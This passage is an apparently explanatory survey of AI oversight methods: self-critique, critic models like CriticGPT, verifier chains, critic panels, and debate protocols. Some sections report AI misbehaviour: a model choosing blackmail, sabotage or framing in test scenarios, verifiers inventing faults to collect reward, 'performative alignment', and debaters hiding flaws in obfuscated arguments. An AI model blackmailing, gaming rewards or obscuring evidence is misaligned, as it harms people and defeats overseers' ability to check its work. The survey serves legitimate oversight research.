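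The trained model also sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to the training data, where many revisions contained repeated emojis, and concluded that self-improvement may require a larger model. One model is weak evidence for that, and cleaning the revisions might have solved the problem. The method also wasn't purely self-improvement, because GPT-4o made the comparisons in the second stage.

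Other developers have written their own constitutions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, hoping Claude would apply them sensibly in unforeseen situations. Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers in line with it and rank possible answers. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s Constitution* that the model's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

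*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that measured what rewriting contributes to training. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 percent of the time. To correct this, they trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted each reply under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply.

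A model trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step, which was hardly better than no training. This is stronger evidence for revision than the 2022 results, because here the first prompt already pointed the model towards the constitution. It still doesn't isolate the effect of criticism, because the reviser was given the relevant section and the experiment didn't test rewriting without that section or choosing the best of several drafts.

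In a related test, changing what the training answers contained helped more than filtering them, at least with a filter that checked only for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts of situations similar to those in the test and kept only those in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate from 22 to 15 percent. They also generated answers with an added instruction that made the model more likely to reason openly about its values. Training on these answers, after applying the same filter, lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

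### Models that score themselves against a rubric

Researchers have also extended the second stage, in which a model supplies the training signal. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a shift from broad principles to scoring rubrics written for each task or request, and then to rubrics that change during training. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model in training scores its own answers, which removes the need for a separate reward model. The method needed fewer resources and improved results on hard tasks, but the paper tested it only on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with scoring criteria written by human experts.

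*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has the model in training write the criteria for grading its answers, acting as a research agent that draws on outside evidence. If a gap in the model's knowledge leads it to omit an important criterion, its answers can omit the same point without losing marks.

An outside judge with expert criteria avoids that problem, though the gains may be modest. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored another model's answers against about seven criteria per request. On 81 requests kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so padding can't explain the rise. But the researchers used the same 81 requests to decide which version of the model to keep, which biases the measured gain upward.

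### Faults that a model does not recognise

The main objection to self-critique is that a model cannot criticise faults it does not recognise. A fault missed while refining a single text stays in that text, but one missed while producing training data can recur in every answer the model later gives.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses a related limit mathematically as the "Critique-Revision Gap". The method succeeds only when the revision has a higher alignment score than the draft. This condition defines success but doesn't show how often revisions fail, and training can tolerate some failures. The survey also warns of "performative alignment", in which a model repeats the language of safety without understanding it. The reassurances in Bai and colleagues' overtrained models look somewhat like this.

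One reply is that a model often fails to apply what it has learned. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Constitutional AI* describes the method as a way to connect what a model has learned about ethics to its behavior. The 2022 experiments support this idea. A model that had just given advice on shoplifting could generate a critique identifying what was wrong with that advice. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers, especially if they reasoned first.

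Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested how well small models can find and remove harm in their own answers. They suppressed refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from the models' internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and revised them. Revision made the answers of the two Llama-based models much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful content.

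Yet on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, Gemma scored 81 percent and Qwen 82. The reasoning model built on Llama scored 77 percent, the lowest of the four, but it reduced harm the most. So knowledge of harm, as such tests measure it, does not guarantee a useful critique. The form of the question also seems to matter a great deal. After the alteration, Qwen nearly always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, even though it could still pick out harmful situations from a list. The alteration may have caused this difference, since it lowered Qwen's score on moral judgements from 74 to 54 percent, close to chance. Unaltered models may therefore have less trouble with such yes-or-no questions.

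The ordinary Llama model often recognised the harm but only added a warning, leaving the harmful content in place.

The objection is stronger when the judging model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering their transcripts with a preference model similar to Claude, and this worked even less well than a judge told exactly which misbehaviour to look for. They think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in those situations, which earlier safety training had barely covered. Naming the misbehaviour in the judge's prompt made up for this, but the researchers could do so only because they already knew what it was.

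### Verifiers that check verifiers

A developer can also bring in outside knowledge by training the critic on expert judgements, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. At first, when they asked their model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

To train that verifier, mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists a proof's faults and then predicts the score. If the mathematicians gave *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. Because the reward depends only on the score, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the faults it listed.

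Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second verifier, which they trained on expert ratings of the first one's criticisms. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the first verifier's reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the second verifier also measured this improvement, and the first had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so some of the rise may not be real.

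The proof writer then learned to criticise its own work. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

0.76 · *R*<sub>proof</sub> + 0.24 · *R*<sub>accuracy</sub> · *R*<sub>quality</sub>,

where *R*<sub>proof</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof, *R*<sub>accuracy</sub> is 1 minus the gap between that score and the writer's own, and *R*<sub>quality</sub> is the rating of its self-criticism. The table shows the clearest cases, with a quality of 1 for sound self-criticism.

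| Proof | Writer's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed, for the right reasons | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing the proof earns the highest. On 31 hard olympiad problems, the average score a verifier gave the final proofs rose as the writer got more rounds of revision, up to eight. Choosing the proof that the writer itself rated highest among 32 separate runs raised the score further.

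In the most ambitious test, which human experts marked, the model kept at least 64 proofs per problem, criticised each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that trained self-criticism can work very well as part of a large search, but they don't show how much the criticism contributed apart from the search.

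In the last two cycles of training, the verifiers replaced the human graders altogether. The first verifier examined each new proof many times, and the second voted on whether the reported faults were real. A proof with no confirmed fault counted as correct. Shao and colleagues checked the labels and found that they agreed well with expert judgement.

Repeating a check protects against chance oversights. If each check has a 10 percent chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is about 0.1 percent. But if the verifier cannot recognise the fault at all, every check misses it, and the flawed proof goes into the next round of training as a correct one.

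## Criticism that helps a judge find flaws

Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians to grade proofs before their verifiers could grade them. People still do the grading on many tasks, and a model's criticism can help them. This is called critique assistance. Nobody has to revise the answer, so critique assistance is judged by whether the person grading finds more real flaws or reaches more correct verdicts.

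### Assisted readers of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model on critiques written by people, then tested whether the model's own critiques helped human raters. The raters read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every fault they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

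Raters with this help found about 50 percent more faults in about the same time. They found fault with 78 percent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 percent without help, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional faults were minor, but raters also found more major ones.

The increase could mean that raters accepted bad objections. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Raters found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them. Assistance hardly changed the proportion of objections that the summaries' writers judged valid, which was 71 percent for assisted raters and 73 percent for unassisted raters. But assisted raters made more objections in total, and the number of invalid ones rose from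 about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic can help a judge only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models recognise flaws that they don't state, by choosing between two answers in two ways:

- **Recognition.** The model estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
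- **Criticism.** The model writes a critique of each answer, people judge how serious a valid fault each critique identifies, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

If selecting answers by recognition works better than selecting them by criticism, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. This was the case for summaries, where the gap did not shrink in larger models, and for logical formulas. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, selecting by criticism worked better.

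The model may have relied on clues such as a writing style that often accompanies poor summaries, which would help it predict a low rating without knowing what was wrong. The gap on summaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was withholding specific objections. Either way, a judge who receives only the critique would lose the information behind the model's prediction.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

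McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. Training on ordinary answers is difficult because raters may not know whether a critique has missed something. They therefore planted the bugs themselves:

1. Paid programmers insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
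2. The same programmers compare several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug is makes it easier to tell which critiques found it.
3. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to earn high scores from it.

Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT bugs. The second figure is the better guide to practical use, because the training data consisted mostly of inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, though some did not know the libraries involved.

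People who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were more comprehensive than those of people alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They included fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, because they often deleted its comments, but people alone made the fewest false complaints. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60 percent of the time, and that OpenAI had begun to bring such critics into its process for rating training data.

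CriticGPT also criticised training examples, most of them not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24 percent seems to cover only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were likely to be worse than average.

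McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help lead to a better model after training. They note that a critic could introduce its own consistent errors into the ratings, which training might amplify.

### More flaws found, more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. They made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 critiques of each answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

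*r* + *λh*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages criticised and *λ* sets how much length counts. A high *λ* gives a longer critique that misses less, and a low one gives a shorter critique with fewer false alarms. They did not know which setting would be best for training.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a similar trade-off for a person who checks a model's claim in steps and rejects it at the first failed check. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true one passes only 97 percent of the time because the person or the model occasionally makes a mistake. After five checks, the person accepts 3 percent of false claims and 86 percent of true ones. After ten, the figures are 0.1 percent and 74 percent. More checking therefore makes sense when accepting a bad answer does much more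 harm than rejecting a good one.

The balance between missing real flaws and reporting false ones varies widely between systems. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, found that the models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement. *PRISM* (2026) compared systems that review scientific papers. About 3.6 percent of the flaws reported by one system, Reviewer2, were imaginary, compared with 16.2 percent for another, CycleReviewer, and Reviewer2 also found exceptionally many real flaws. A better critic can therefore reduce both errors, whereas making the same critic report more flaws usually reduces one and increases the other.

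Asking one critic to review a text again seems to be a poor use of extra computing. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested this on documents with deliberately inserted errors. It measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of reported errors that are real and the share of real errors that are reported. A single review scored 0.376, while reviews over several rounds scored 0.263 to 0.303. The later rounds found a few more errors but added false alarms much faster, perhaps because a critic that has already listed the obvious problems starts reporting doubtful ones when the prompt asks for more. The paper recommends separate reviews in parallel instead.

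### Criticising the criticism

When an answer is too hard for a judge to assess, a critique of it may be easier to assess. For example, finding a gap in a long proof may be hard, but a critique that points to a particular line gives the judge much less to check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest repeating this step by critiquing the critique, on the theory that each level is easier to assess than the one below.

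In one procedure, two people answer a question. A critic reads both solutions, compares them and gives an answer, which may differ from both. A second-level critic reads the solutions and two such critiques and answers again, and a third level works the same way. Higher levels combine more attempts at the question, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that criticism is easier.

Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a vote that took similar effort. A second-level critique uses five pieces of work (two solutions, two critiques and the second-level critique itself). They compared it with a vote among five solutions and with a vote among three critiques of the same two solutions. The participants were 32 graduates, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

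| Task | One solution | Five solutions, vote | Three critiques, vote | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Second-level critiques beat a vote among solutions by 4.5 points on average, but beat a vote among first-level critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question in 64. Reading and comparing other people's work clearly helped, but the evidence that criticising a critique helps further is weak.

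Wen and colleagues also had people judge Qwen 2.5 models' answers to mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the people did. With the 72B model on mathematics, people scored 43.8 percent alone, 68.8 percent after reading two of the model's solutions, and 70.3 percent after also reading two of its critiques. The model's own solutions were right 63.3 percent of the time, so people and the model together did better than either alone. Adding a third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. This part of the study had no voting control.

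Models gained much less from criticising their own critiques. The reason is clearest in the results for Qwen 2.5 14B on difficult questions. As a first-level critic, it was right 98.4 percent of the time when both solutions were right, 1.1 percent when both were wrong, and 55.5 percent when one was right and one wrong. It nearly always accepted an answer it had been given, and it did little better than chance at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. At the third level, the last figure was 52.3 percent. Extra levels can't correct a mistake if the critics accept whatever the level below agrees on.

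### When a critique helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, a critic states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic is free to agree, unlike a critic prompted to find a fault. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge's rate of accepting bad answers was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower than when it heard only from the model that wrote them, while its rate of rejecting good answers hardly changed. Further exchanges after the first critique made almost no difference.

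The other two pairs gained nothing because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and because the judge checked the answer itself less often once it had a critique to read. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

Even in the successful pairs, the judge was only about as accurate as the critic, so a developer could have obtained similar accuracy by asking the critic for a verdict directly. A judge is still worth keeping because the critic might be wrong or misleading, but it protects against this only if it checks the criticism. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite an earlier study of fact-checking that found the same danger for people. Explanations from a model made them faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

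### What a panel adds to one critic

The effect of several critics depends on how the judge combines their objections. Suppose each critic objects to 30 percent of flawed answers and 10 percent of sound ones, and the critics err independently.

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic objects | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Any of three critics objects | 65.7% | 27.1% |
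| At least two of three object | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Acting on any single objection catches many more flaws but raises many more false alarms. Requiring two objections removes most false alarms but misses more flaws. If the three critics always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the same figures as one critic.

Real critics fall between these cases. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a recent OpenAI model review short programs by a Claude model. The 110 defective programs had passed the tests that the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones. A single reading flagged 10.7 percent of them. Counting a program as flagged if any of eight readings flagged it raised that share to 30.0 percent, but also flagged 16.0 percent of correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised these figures to 48.2 and 36.0 percent.

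Eight independent readings that each caught 10.7 percent of defects would together have caught about 60 percent, twice the actual figure. Part of the shortfall is because some defects are harder to see than others. Two model raters judged that 44 of the 57 defects that all three families missed concerned behaviour the program's specification didn't settle. Adding critics can't help much when the text they read doesn't determine what is correct.

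If only one program in ten were defective, about 17 percent of the programs flagged by the eight readings and about 13 percent of those flagged by the 20 pooled readings would be defective, so the judge would spend most of the time dismissing objections to programs without defects.

Changing the critic's instructions can matter more than adding critics. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the number of defective programs flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs flagged also seemed to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, though that change could be due to chance.

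The largest benefit of a panel often comes from the second critic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found this when it combined one to six model reviews to detect contradictions in papers, though accuracy was still rising at six. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models rather than asking one repeatedly, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the second model's capability. The strongest reviewers from other model families had an F1 score of about 32 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for the original model in a fresh conversation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lightweight reviewers scored 24 to 27 percent. About 9 percent of the false alarms from other models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's training data, as when a reviewer objected that a real software tool did not exist.

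Reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, give a rough measure of how much each additional critic contributes. Many of the people who submit these reviews now use language models to write or polish them. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) extracted the separate problems that each review raised. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the first two in the 2026 cycle and 5.46 in the 2027 cycle, although individual reviews did not list fewer problems. Two reviews of the same paper also shared more problems when a detector attributed both to language models than when it attributed neither. Greater overlap leaves the judge with fewer problems to consider, though a problem that two reviewers notice may be more likely to be real.

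### How similar models' mistakes are

A panel of different models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

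Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even two people who never met might choose the same one. But the cause of a shared error hardly matters for a panel of critics, since none of them will object to a wrong answer they all believe.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more simply because both are often right. It is

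*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models agree on 70 percent of questions and chance would produce 50 percent, *κ* is 0.4. Across 130 models, similarity to other developers' models of comparable accuracy rose with accuracy. If the trend has continued in the stronger models released since, panels of leading models now have more blind spots in common than these figures suggest.

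A judge's similarity to the model it is judging also affects its verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct, but 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen 2.5 7B's 41 percent.

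Making one critic an ordinary program is a more dependable way to get critics that miss different flaws. Dong planted faults in 140 scientific datasets or data items. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated. In a separate test on reported results, a program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared throughout. The model flagged 23 of those 25, though only 21 of its objections identified a real fault.

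### A leader instead of a judge

In a loop such as CritiCS, the reader receives only the finished story, not the criticism. If the leader accepts a bad suggestion, the reviser incorporates it into the story, and the reader may dislike the result without knowing which suggestion caused the problem or what the original text was. A programmer who reads a false complaint from CriticGPT, by contrast, can delete it and leave the code alone.

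The leader and the critics are also usually copies of the same model. In the experiments with weaker judges, a critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and a copy of the same model can get that advantage only from its prompt or sources. This may matter less for stories, where the leader compares suggestions instead of deciding whether an answer is correct.

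Criticism that helps a judge may do little for a reviser. In work by Saunders and colleagues, model-written critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27 to 45 percent. Critiques of the same kind also helped large models improve their summaries, particularly when the models first chose the most helpful of several critiques. But with roughly equal computing, this worked only about as well as choosing the best of eight new summaries, and choosing the best of eight rewrites made without any critique seemed to work better.

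## Debate before a weaker judge

A critique can mislead a judge who is unable to check it. Oversight debate adds a second model that gains by exposing the misleading claim. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for their supervisors, in a paper called *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its simplest form, the game has four steps:

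1. Two models receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each model better at winning.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob responds that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this, but now has one fact to check instead of having to consider everything about both places. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska.

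The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test for each kind of judge and task.

"AI safety via debate" supports the idea that debate can help a weaker judge with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A fast judge who reads one answer can handle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. It includes problems that take exponential time by known methods but need little memory. For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the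 count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After about 20 halvings, they are disputing a single number, which the judge can test.

### What the debaters stand to gain

In oversight debate, training rewards a model for winning, which encourages it to report flaws in its opponent's case. Peer debate has no such reward for exposing another copy's mistake, and neither do critic loops with a leader. In CritiCS, for example, the sociologist critic is not rewarded when the leader picks its suggestion or penalized when the suggestion spoils the story.

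Competition can give debaters a reason to be honest only if they are trained. Most experiments instead prompt models to argue, which, like assigning a persona, gives them no incentive to win. These experiments can test whether opposing arguments help a judge, but not whether competition makes models honest.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the primes example, Bob has to know which half contains the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how a dishonest debater can exploit this, a problem they credit to Barnes (2020). Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But to find out which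 one, he would have to factor the number, and no known method does this efficiently, so he loses the debate.

Such obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. An earlier remedy required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up the main advantage of debate. Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short by changing Bob's task:

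1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims and does not have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.
5. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only after naming the direction of the error correctly. Bob's later estimates reveal errors in the earlier ones, and the person's judgement settles the last one.

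If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which, Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The guarantee for an honest Alice has two main conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most *ρε*, where *ρ* measures the argument's sensitivity. With *ρ* = 4, a 5 percent doubt about each subclaim leaves at most a 20 percent doubt about the conclusion. An argument with ten steps that all have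 to hold has *ρ* = 10, so the same doubts could leave a 50 percent doubt about its conclusion.

If the only available arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects that answer, but it still protects against false ones. This protection holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

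### Checking a random subclaim

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*:

1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and states which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation.
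4. Alice breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats for *d* levels. A person then checks the final subclaim, and Alice wins if the answer given for it is right.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a certain method, and lists 66 that do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and Alice loses for relying on an argument that is too sensitive to errors. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so Alice gains no advantage by hiding it.

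Each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ<sup>d</sup>*. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3 levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. Checking everything could mean judging 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000, final subclaims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol that relies only on human judgements can use substantially fewer of them.

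An honest Alice must still find an argument that isn't too sensitive and be able to answer its subclaims. A proof with 99 essential steps has a sensitivity of 99, so the method saves nothing for such a proof. In the theory, human judgements are also correct by definition. If people wrongly rejected a true final subclaim 1 percent of the time, and one loss in 190 runs were enough to reject the whole claim, a true claim would be rejected about 85 percent of the time.

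### Consultancy and the first experiments

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge, who can often ask questions, decides whether to accept it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which reports experiments with people. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, many of the judges' errors in those experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, since nobody challenges its arguments. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the model argues for its own answer.

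*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested tasks where the judge had all the information, and found smaller gains or none. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly in such tasks.

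Each design is an imperfect stand-in for a person overseeing a far more capable system. When the judge can't see a passage, debaters can help just by quoting it, which may not test whether the judge can follow a difficult argument. A weak model used as judge may reason too poorly to benefit from any argument.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), a critic that was free to agree helped in three of five pairs of models. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the judge could see each one in full. The score is the average of the judge's F1 for identifying right answers and its F1 for identifying wrong ones, out of 100. The table shows the gain over open consultancy.

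| Task | Debating model | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy worked better with that prompt. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gains on code, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did not run this control on the puzzles, where two of the three large gains occurred.

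### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison of human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only concerned exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

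The study had 507 human judges across all its conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate alone, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who talked to a consultant. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but that group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and people who guess again tend to drift back towards 50. At the end, 53 of 92 people were correct after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. So the evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

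Models started from a very different position, as the percentages of correct choices show.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

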